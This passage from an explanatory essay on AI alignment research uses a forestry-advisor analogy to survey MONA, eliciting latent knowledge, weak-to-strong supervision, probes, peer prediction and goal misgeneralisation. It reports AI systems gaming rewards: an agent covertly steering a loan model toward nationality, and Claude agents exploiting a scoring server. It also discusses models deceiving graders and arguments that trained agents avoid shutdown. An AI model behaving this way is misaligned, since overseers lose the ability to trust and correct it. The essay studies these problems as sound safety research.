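The overseer's estimates didn't have to be very good. In the programming task, they assessed whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered enough cases. In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to estimates based on a well-behaved policy. With more noise, the agent needed to look more steps ahead to do well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a range of steps over which it solved the task without blocking the camera. This is encouraging for foresters whose forecasts are noisy, but it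 is much weaker evidence for foresters who all overrate the same saplings, because shared errors don't cancel out as random ones do.

### Forecasts that depend on the outcome

Basing the approval on results brought the hacking back in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and rewarded the first step according to the copy's decision. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use the applicant's nationality without being told what it was.

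They therefore recommend that approval should depend on whether a step looks useful to the overseer, not on what it leads to. One of the safest options is for overseers to predict how they would finish the job themselves. A more permissive option is to use a prediction market, but traders might spot a hack and bet that it will score well. Running the agent's whole plan in a simulator removes most of the protection, because the agent again learns from the plan's results, much as in ordinary training. The agent still has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

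The drawback of MONA's protection is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo would probably never have learned it under MONA. Similarly, training on foresters' forecasts would give an advisor little incentive to suggest a planting scheme that works for reasons no forester understands. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, for which they think monitoring is probably enough.

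### Do short episodes produce longer-term aims?

MONA also provides slight evidence against the idea that a policy trained short-sightedly will start to work towards later rewards without any incentive to do so. In the programming task, the models sometimes tried multi-step hacks during training, but MONA didn't reinforce them and the models didn't adopt them. However, the episodes had only two steps, and a long-term aim that didn't affect the agent's behaviour in these tasks wouldn't have shown up in the results.

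Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that short-sighted training guarantees short-sighted behaviour. Other training may give a model a character that leads it to plan ahead, and they point out that models trained to predict one token at a time can still write coherent paragraphs. That comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Carlsmith notes, standard language models learn to do computation at one token that helps them predict later ones, so their incentivised episode is longer than a single token.

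*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) bears on the question less directly. It compares agents that learned to use a computer's command line from examples of different lengths. On one text-editing task, an agent with a medium training horizon succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took an average of 13 rounds. An agent with twice that horizon succeeded in 3 of 8 and took an average of 23. On another task, the second agent often had a working program but broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem. A longer training horizon made the agents more persistent, even on tasks where persistence did harm. This persistence was within a task, though, and doesn't show that the agents cared about what happened afterward.

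*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, varied how long agents ran after receiving a goal in their instructions. In one setting, agents were given a different goal for an intermediate phase, and the longer that phase lasted, the further their stated goals moved from the original one. The longest runs exceeded 140,000 tokens. So even a goal that developers state explicitly may not last through a long run, which is a problem for an agency that wants its advisor to keep aiming for an old forest for years.

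Neither study varied the delay before feedback while keeping the task the same. The agency could do that by training some advisors on one-year counts and others on five-year counts, then having both groups choose between a better count and a forest likely to last longer, judging by records from old plantations. If the advisors trained on five-year counts more often accepted a lower count for a longer-lasting forest, that would support Carlsmith's hunch about longer episodes.

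## Whether training on checkable cases carries over to uncheckable ones

Suppose the planting advisor has read enough about tree diseases to predict that one of the two oak seed sources will fail at thirty years, and none of the foresters knows this. The advisor could tell the agency which seed to avoid, so the agency wouldn't have to wait fifty years to find out. But the foresters can grade the advisor only on questions they can check, such as which species tolerate wet ground. An advisor that learns to answer those questions correctly might also tell the truth about the disease, or it might say whatever a forester would expect to hear.

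### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and traps. Its *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out plans whose predicted footage people rate highly. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the footage alone. A plan that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal gets as high a rating as one that keeps the real diamond safe.

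To predict the footage correctly after such a swap, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers could train the reporter on scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and then hope that its answers stay true when a stronger AI does things people can't follow.

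Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions, and gives the answer that a person watching would believe.

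| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | The diamond | Safe | Safe | Yes |
| A thief walked out with it | An empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen | Yes |
| A thief clumsily taped a photograph over the lens | A photograph with visible tape | Stolen | Stolen | Yes |
| A thief left a perfect fake | The diamond | Stolen | Safe | No |

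The two reporters, the human simulator and the translator, give different answers only when there is a perfect fake, and developers can't train on that case because nobody watching could label it correctly. Adding more cases that people can check doesn't help, since both reporters get all of them right. Labelling errors favour the human simulator. If a person mistakes a fake for the real diamond during training, the simulator repeats the mistake and is marked right, while the translator is marked wrong for its correct answer.

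Christiano compared honest and instrumental policies in much the same way in his earlier argument about inaccessible information. This problem also arises only if the system knows more than its graders.

### Three training strategies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test training strategies with a game. A "builder" proposes a strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible case in which the strategy would produce something like the human simulator. One coherent case, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a strategy, because they want a method that works however the network turns out.

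One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the operator exploits a flaw in the camera's software that an observer doesn't think of. A reporter that simulates this observer answers "safe" and is marked wrong. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that simulates a perfectly thorough observer, who checks every software flaw a person could think of. This reporter gets all the operator's cases right, but it still answers "safe" if the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows. Similarly, if the agency asked a plant pathologist to set questions that fool ordinary foresters, it could end up with an advisor that imitates pathologists.

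Another strategy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator must model how people reason, while a direct translator only has to find a few facts in the predictor. But the human model stays the same size, while translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts become less like ours. If the predictor works with atoms, even "the diamond is in the room" may need a long translation, and past some point the human simulator is simpler. Limiting the reporter's computing time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues find this second counterexample less conclusive because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

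The builder can also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, because a human simulator needs only the footage and so would work with almost any predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to testing a Chinese interpreter you suspect of making things up. If you play a recording in Japanese and the interpreter "translates" it as smoothly as before, the interpreter is a fraud. The breaker counters with a simulator that memorises what its own predictor looks like and gives nonsense answers when connected to another.

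These counterexamples show that the strategies can fail, but not how often. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that some people expect the simplest strategy, training on easy questions, to work in practice. They report that Christiano gives about a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

To see what networks do in practice, researchers at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger "student" on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

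PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the questions right, the copy trained on correct answers gets 90, and the student gets 75, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that does no better than its supervisor recovers none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What improved it |
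|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% in some cases where the models were closer in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers |

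With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence reward raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The reward worked by letting the student's answers differ from labels it rated as unlikely. However, recovery was lowest on learning what people want from a chatbot, which is the task closest to the one that matters here.

Burns and colleagues think students outperform their supervisors because they already have the right concept from pretraining, so the labels only need to indicate which concept to use. The mathematical analysis in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise assumes that pretraining has already taught the strong model the features relevant to the task. A student that perfectly fitted unlimited labels would reproduce all of its supervisor's errors and recover none of the performance gap. Burns and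 colleagues saw signs of this when the gap between the models was large, with accuracy often rising and then falling during the first pass through the labels. On language tasks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but identifying the peak requires the correct answers.

Surprisingly, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but it may not hold with human supervisors. Language models get plenty of practice predicting people during pretraining, but the students had no particular practice predicting a small model's errors, so a model should learn to simulate a human supervisor more easily. The students were also probably pretrained on text by people who could do many of the tasks well, which may have made their knowledge unusually easy to bring out. In a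 partial check of this concern, an image model pretrained without labels still did much better than the weak model that supervised it.

### Weak supervision since 2025

More recent methods try to use weak labels only where they help. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model identify when it needs them. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, which labels are correct, and removes the doubtful ones. On world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the remaining labels matched, and sometimes outperformed, students trained on correct answers.

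This works if the supervisor's errors show up in its internal activity. A small model may process a question differently when it is guessing. But a forester who trusts an outdated manual isn't guessing, and may be as sure about the seed source that will fail as about the one that will do well. Training the filter presumably also requires examples where someone knows whether the supervisor was right.

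*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards, or rewards that a model generates for itself. In models that generalised, the training reward and performance on new problems rose together for a long time. Models that reached their maximum reward quickly had mostly memorised. A small Llama model failed in all three settings until the researchers first trained it on more text from the subject and on written-out reasoning. It then generalised in all three. A fast rise in training reward is therefore a useful warning sign that developers can spot without knowing any correct answers, although a slow rise doesn't show that the reward itself is right.

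In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude agents looked for better ways to use a weak model to train a strong one. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap in seven days. The agents recovered 97 per cent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that automating this kind of research is already practical.

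This is much weaker evidence about uncheckable questions than the figure suggests. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents had access to a server that evaluated their attempts, and the gains disappeared in production. Anthropic also reports that the agents exploited the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated, and it limits its conclusion to problems whose outcomes someone can grade. An agent that can repeatedly measure the recovery is using the correct answers to choose its method, even if the student never trains on them. An agency that asked the agents how to train its advisor to be truthful about the disease would have no such score to give them.

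### Reading the network instead of its answers

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. If a network represents the truth internally but outputs something else, a probe might still recover the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this on models they had trained to make mistakes.

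Mallen and colleagues trained 96 models to answer true-or-false questions correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and with systematic errors when the name was Bob. With addition, for example, the models accepted 325 + 418 = 743 for Alice, but for Bob they accepted 843, the true sum with its first digit raised by one. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the true answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. They then applied the probes to Bob's prompts, where the two differ.

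The best kind of probe mostly followed the truth, recovering 89 per cent of the gap between following Bob's errors and following the correct answers. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, and the best kind still recovered 75 per cent. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. In the harder test, the gap ran from 0.53 to 0.87, so recovering 75 per cent means a score just under 0.8. The percentage recovered varied by subject, from 40 per cent on a set of science questions to over 90 per cent on others.

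This is good evidence that a network can keep a usable representation of the truth while it outputs something false, and that a probe trained only on easy, trustworthy examples can find it. But Mallen and colleagues created the errors by lightly fine-tuning pretrained models, and they trained the same models to answer correctly for Alice. An advisor that had spent all its training pleasing foresters might not represent the truth in a form that a probe could find as easily.

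Researchers have since built more flexible tools, some of which train a second model to answer questions about the first model's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the same model, so that the persona can draw directly on information stored in the model.

### When something else is easier to notice than truth

Standard test datasets may make these methods look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and prompts on datasets with difficulties that developers are likely to meet in practice. Some methods used no correct answers. For their easy-to-hard method, they trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material such as solutions to school maths problems.

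| Difficulty | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion appears in the prompt | Pick the correct maths solution when a character agrees with one of the two at random | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| Another feature is more conspicuous than truth | Judge whether political statements are factually correct | Nearly all methods tracked the statements' political leaning better than their truth |
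| Bad cases are rare | Detect malicious computer commands after training on data that was 99 or 100% safe | Only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, and only with the larger model |
| There is no correct answer | Score political opinions mixed with maths solutions | The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths |

The easy-to-hard probe did well on the malicious commands because it never used the lopsided training data. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Combining the approaches sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the whole model, and they acknowledge that some of their mixtures were artificial.

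For the planting advisor, "foresters would agree with this" is likely to be a conspicuous feature, and it matches the truth on every question the foresters can check. The results on opinions in the prompt are therefore a bad sign, although the losses were far from total. Training on checkable cases currently seems to carry over to uncheckable ones often enough to be useful, but not reliably enough to depend on.

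### Training "without verifiers"

Some papers describe reinforcement learning in fields without an automatic *verifier*, a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) removes the verifier but still needs a known *reference answer* to every training question, so it does not solve the problem of uncheckable cases.

In Yu and colleagues' method, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The training program replaces that answer with the reference answer and measures the probability the model assigns to each reference token after the reasoning. The reward is the average of those probabilities minus the average without any reasoning, with negative results counted as zero. If the reference answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is about 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 barely changes the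 average but multiplies the product of the three by five, which is one reason they use the average.

The method raised a Qwen model's average score on seven tests from 40.9 to 53.6, slightly more than training with a rule-based checker did. It can handle correct answers with very different wording, which a simple checker can't. But it needs a reference answer. To use it for the oak disease, the agency would already have to know which seed source fails, and that is what it wants to learn from the advisor.

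TTRL, one of the methods that Yu and colleagues use for comparison, does train without reference answers. The model answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. This raised the same model's average to 50.4. But if 60 attempts out of 100 reach the same wrong answer, training rewards those 60 and penalises any correct attempt.

### Consistency checks

When nobody knows the answer, developers can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. If the advisor gives an oak an 80 per cent chance of surviving fifty years and a 40 per cent chance of dying before then, at least one figure is wrong. But consistent figures can also be wrong, since 80 and 20 per cent would pass the check, and so would 20 and 80.

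*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows that consistency can nevertheless work well as a training signal. Its method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on those labels. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way performed about as well as one trained with human labels. The method also did much better than human supervision at telling an author's gender from a writing sample, a task on which language models far outperform people.

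An earlier method, *contrast-consistent search*, looks for a pattern of internal activity that gives a statement and its negation opposite, confident scores. Even if it finds the right pattern, it doesn't establish whether a high score means "true" or "false", because swapping the two everywhere is just as consistent. Mallen and colleagues used labelled examples to settle this. When they trained the probe on all the questions, including the hard and untruthful ones, it recovered only 15 per cent of the gap on Bob's hard questions.

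Stricter checks can compare answers across situations. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for two nearly identical scenarios, only one of which has visible signs of tampering. A human simulator would report tampering only in that scenario, and the difference might expose it. Their counterexample is a reporter that works out what the checks are and invents a consistent story to pass them. They consider this counterexample far from conclusive, because inventing such a story might take more computation than telling the truth.

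### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* compares reports from different sources. Economists developed it to reward people for honest reports when nobody can verify them, as when students grade each other's essays. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate "expert" model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely each answer is. A model's answer A earns a reward for helping the expert predict another model's answer B:

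score = log P(B | A) − log P(B)

Suppose three advisors say yes or no to whether trees from a certain seed source will live for fifty years. Before seeing any answer, the expert assigns yes and no a probability of 0.5 each. After seeing one advisor's answer, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to another advisor giving the same answer. An advisor then scores log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, for agreeing with another advisor and log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, for disagreeing.

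| Answers | Score of an advisor that says yes | Score of an advisor that says no |
|---|---|---|
| All three say yes because they read the same outdated manual | 1.18 | – |
| Two say yes from the manual, and one says no because it knows about the disease | −1.02 | −3.22 |

Advisors that all make the same error get the highest possible score here, and the one advisor that is right gets the lowest. The scores depend only on what the advisors report, so they would be the same whether or not the disease ever arrived.

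Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no model expects to gain by lying while the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives the models a higher expected score. Both results assume that all the models and the expert have the same beliefs about how the answers relate. Under that assumption, an advisor that believes "no" also expects the others to believe "no" with probability 0.9, so it expects to score 0.37 per comparison for honesty and −1.39 for lying. But an advisor that knows the others have read the outdated manual expects them to say "yes", and can score higher by saying "yes" too. A further theorem allows beliefs to differ if the pool of models is large and the experts' beliefs are representative of it. That theorem doesn't help if the whole pool learned from the same manual. In all these results, honesty means reporting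 what one believes, whether or not it is true.

Longer answers may give an informed advisor a better chance of earning a reward. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong. An advisor that explained both the disease and the fault in the manual could therefore be rewarded for helping the expert predict the mistaken answers.

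Experiments with peer prediction are promising for deception that the models don't share. Rewards from an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost in deliberately harmful training. A model asked to judge answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

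Results with people are more mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which paid online workers quickly coordinated on untruthful reports that earned them more. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to adjust the payments so that truth-telling pays best. But *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that rules designed for people with simple yes-or-no evidence can give people with graded beliefs a reason to misreport, especially when close to undecided.

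*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes another problem. If everyone reporting can see a signal that takes little effort to observe, such as an essay's title, they can base their reports on it and agree without doing the work of judging. The paper proves that occasional spot checks by a trusted evaluator give stronger guarantees than many forms of peer prediction and need less access to the truth. The agency can spot-check answers about seedlings, but not answers about the forest in fifty years.

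### Scoring the tests requires the answers

Researchers can report a recovery of 75 or 97 per cent only because they know the correct answers. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't run their experiment in fields where human experts really struggle, because they would have no correct answers to score the probes against. The test on authors' gender avoids only part of this problem. People find the task hard, but researchers can still check the answers against a record of the author.

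Access to the answers can also influence which methods look good. Burns and colleagues compared their student models with the correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks to limit the effect. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method without correct answers could fail on a real task, and developers might not notice until the failure did serious harm.

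The agency could make its test more realistic by hiding answers it already has from the foresters who grade the advisor. It could add greenhouse results for a hundred older seed sources to the advisor's reading, keep them from the foresters, and train the advisor only on questions the foresters can check. It could then ask the advisor which of the hundred resist disease. If the advisor repeated the foresters' mistakes, the agency would have good reason to distrust it about the new oaks. Correct answers would be more reassuring, but the advisor would have read them in a document, whereas it would have to work out for itself that the new seed source will fail.

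## What the system does when an untrained outcome comes within reach

Suppose every plot in the advisor's training was bare ground. After release, the agency gives the system access to an account for hiring crews, and a landowner asks what to do with a four-hundred-year-old wood. No reward in training depended on an ancient wood, but the system now has to choose whether to keep or clear one.

Training data alone can't determine what the system will do when an untrained outcome comes within reach. That depends on what the network learns easily, which experiments have begun to show.

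### Rewards that behaviour can't reveal

Imagine an observer who watches an agent's every move in training and tries to work out which reward function would explain its choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculate how much such an observer could learn from unlimited data. Their Theorem 3.4 concerns an agent that usually picks the best action but sometimes makes mistakes. It states that the agent's behaviour determines its reward function *up to S′-redistribution, potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions*. In other words, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when these three kinds of change can turn one into the other. The terms mean the following:

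- A *transition* is a state, an action and the state that follows. It is *unreachable* if no sequence of possible transitions from a starting state includes it.
- A *mask* of some transitions replaces their rewards with any numbers at all.
- *Potential shaping* is Ng, Harada and Russell's method of rewarding progress between states and taking the reward back for any retreat.
- *S′-redistribution* changes how an action's reward depends on the state that follows, but keeps the action's average reward the same.
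- The agent's mistakes follow a fixed pattern. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · A), where A compares the action's long-run reward with that of the best action, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The theorem also covers agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied.

Potential shaping and S′-redistribution are harmless while the environment stays the same, because they don't change which actions are best. The mask is harmless only while the unreachable transitions stay unreachable.

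We can see this in a decision process with two states, in which each episode ends after one choice. Training always starts on a bare plot, and nothing leads from there to the ancient wood. The reward functions R_keep and R_clear differ only in the ancient wood:

| State and action | Reachable in training? | R_keep | R_clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare plot, recommend oak | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Bare plot, recommend poplar | Yes | 0 | 0 |
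| Ancient wood, keep it | No | 1 | 0 |
| Ancient wood, clear it | No | 0 | 1 |

With β at 2, the agent recommends oak on 88 per cent of bare plots under either function, so a million more bare plots wouldn't help the observer tell which one it follows. But the agent keeps the ancient wood 88 per cent of the time if it follows R_keep, and clears it 88 per cent of the time if it follows R_clear.

More detailed feedback about the same episodes doesn't help either. Skalse and colleagues show that the mask remains even if the observer knows the exact total reward of every episode, or has unlimited comparisons between whole episodes. It shrinks if people also compare fragments of behaviour that begin in states the agent can't reach. For example, the agency could describe an ancient wood to foresters and ask whether they would keep or clear it, although no training episode contains one. Someone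 would have to think of that case first. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, and the right pattern of mistakes in people's answers, the reward would remain undetermined only for *impossible* transitions, which the environment never allows from any state.

### Small changes in the environment

S′-redistribution can cause trouble even when no new state becomes reachable. Suppose an action leads to a healthy plot or a failed one with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in either case, and another gives 4 for the healthy plot and −2 for the failed one. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. If a wetter climate then raises the chance of a healthy plot to 90 per cent, the first function still averages 1, but the second averages 3.4. If it instead lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the second averages −1.4.

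Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an action has different consequences after release than it had in training. Then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the training behaviour and gives the action that average reward. The result does not hold if the reward can depend only on the current state and action, and not on the state that follows, but that is a strong restriction for an agency that wants to reward results.

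These theorems are about an observer's knowledge, and an observer's ignorance doesn't make the system's behaviour random. Friedl and colleagues link the theorems to trained agents. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training situation, and they prove that training in one *may* produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Their lemma doesn't give the probability of this happening, which is what a developer would most like to know.

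### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to supply one for the choice of whether to accept being shut down. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the trained agent took the best action in every state it visited during training. In the example with the two states, R_keep and R_clear are both in the set.

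The agent then enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others let it continue. Training did not constrain the rewards of the states that follow, so swapping those rewards turns one goal compatible with training into another. The argument is based on counting how many of these goals favour shutdown.

Suppose an agent can shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there. It values each later step half as much as the one before, so a room's reward counts twice in total if the agent stays forever, while the reward for shutting down counts once. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 8, 3, 2 and 1 to the shutdown state and the three rooms, and each is a different goal. In 6 of them, shutdown has the 8, and the agent prefers it because staying in the best room is worth only 6. In the other 18, a room has the 8 and staying there is worth 16, so the agent avoids shutdown under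 three quarters of these goals.

If an agent could keep returning to any of n states, and it values the future highly enough, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, even if none of them is about survival. With 99 such states, that is 99 per cent of the goals. This is because the agent can collect a reward repeatedly if it keeps running, but only once if it shuts down.

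Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result and ask for work that relaxes them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that no reward is negative. If continuing to run could involve losses, shutdown might be a good way to avoid them. They also assume that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training. This last assumption fails for the planting advisor if avoiding shutdown means going back to giving advice, since training did affect how it values that.

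Making a prediction by counting the compatible goals assumes that training is equally likely to produce each of them. If it isn't, 99 per cent of the goals could favour avoiding shutdown while training almost always produced one of the other 1 per cent.

### What counting goals can prove

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against this kind of reasoning in general. They focus mainly on Carlsmith's version of the argument that training will tend to produce schemers because so many goals lead to scheming.

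They answer with a parody of the argument. A network is trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that fits those examples could give any of 19,999 sums for each of the other 99,999,008 problems. Almost all such functions get nearly all the other problems wrong, so by the same reasoning the network should fail on new problems. In practice, networks learn to add. Larger networks can represent even more bad functions, yet they usually generalise better.

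A network can do well on its training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained such networks. These were usually close, in their parameters, to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Training is therefore much more likely to find some solutions than others that fit the data equally well. This tendency is its *inductive bias*.

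Belrose and Pope also object to treating a goal as a separate part of a network that training fills in. In their view, a network learns habits that particular situations trigger, and people call some of the resulting patterns "goals". To predict what the advisor does with an ancient wood, we should then ask which habits its training data illustrate, rather than pick a goal from a list. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

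In the comments on the essay, several readers defended a revised argument that counts networks instead of functions. Simple rules leave many of a network's parameters free, so many different networks implement each one. Counting this way, we correctly predict that a network will learn addition. But the simplest goal that fits the training data needn't be the one the developers wanted. Another reader asked what counting contributes once simplicity determines the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is near 0.6.

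A different reply is that addition is a poor comparison for a very capable system. A system that understood its situation could have almost any goal and still give the right answers in training, because that would help it pursue the goal later. All those goals would fit the training data, however varied it was. This is a fair point about systems that already have long-term goals and plan around their own training, but it doesn't show that training produces such systems, and a count of goals can't show it either. The dispute continues. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the argument as applying when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and an inductive bias could be such a reason.

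Belrose and Pope seem right that n/(n + 1) isn't a probability. But their evidence mostly concerns new cases governed by the same rule as the old ones. One simple rule fits the addition examples, and it is the rule people want. For the ancient wood, "keep" and "clear" may be equally simple continuations of what the advisor learned on bare plots. Skalse and colleagues write that when the reachable states differ greatly between training and use, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. Both sides can agree that this bias determines the result and still disagree about whether the result is usually what developers want.

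### Experiments with game-playing agents

Experimenters can measure the bias by training an agent where two goals always coincide, then testing it where they differ. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first such demonstrations in neural-network agents. One is the coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier, which played the game CoinRun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain goal misgeneralisation.

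| What went together in training | How the test separated it | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|
| The coin and the right-hand end of the level | The coin was in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end |
| The cheese and the upper right corner of a maze | The cheese was in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Yellow and the shape of a diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the yellow gem, 89% of the time |
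| Collecting keys and opening chests, with chests plentiful | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys, including useless ones |

The test with the gem and the line is the clearest case of a bias determining what the agent pursues when training leaves it open. The agent earned its reward from a yellow line, and nothing in training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered. Most people would probably call the target "the line", but the network relied on the colour.

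The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through new mazes, but they went to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure is more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse states than an incompetent one.

Success rates can hide the error. In a later test described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, because a coin often lies on the way. The gap of under 4 points could come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. That agent didn't seek out the coin and carried on past it.

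Even two parts of one system can learn different goals from the same training. In the CoinRun agents, the critic gave its highest estimates of future reward next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor, which chose the moves, went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. If it had shared the critic's goal, it would have stopped at the wall. The reward had been correct at every step of training, but neither part had learned to value the coin.

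### How much variety is enough?

A little variety in training can fix the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, agents pursued it far more often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in a level, including parts where it had never seen one. This supports Belrose and Pope, because many odd rules would have fitted the training levels without leading the agent to a coin on the far left.

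The maze agent needed more variety in training. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region near the corner. Even when the region was small, heading for the corner no longer guaranteed success, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variety an agent needs therefore depends on the task, and we can't determine it from the reward.

Developers also can't tell from ordinary levels whether they have trained the system on enough levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents in two maze tasks scored well on levels where the two goals agreed, whatever the training method or mix of levels. Their scores differed only on levels that separated the goals. For the planting advisor, the equivalent of a randomly placed coin is a few training plots with an ancient wood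 and a reward that depends on what happens to it. That works for ancient woods, but developers can't include a fifty-year outcome in even 2 per cent of the training episodes.

### A language model that learned to answer "A"

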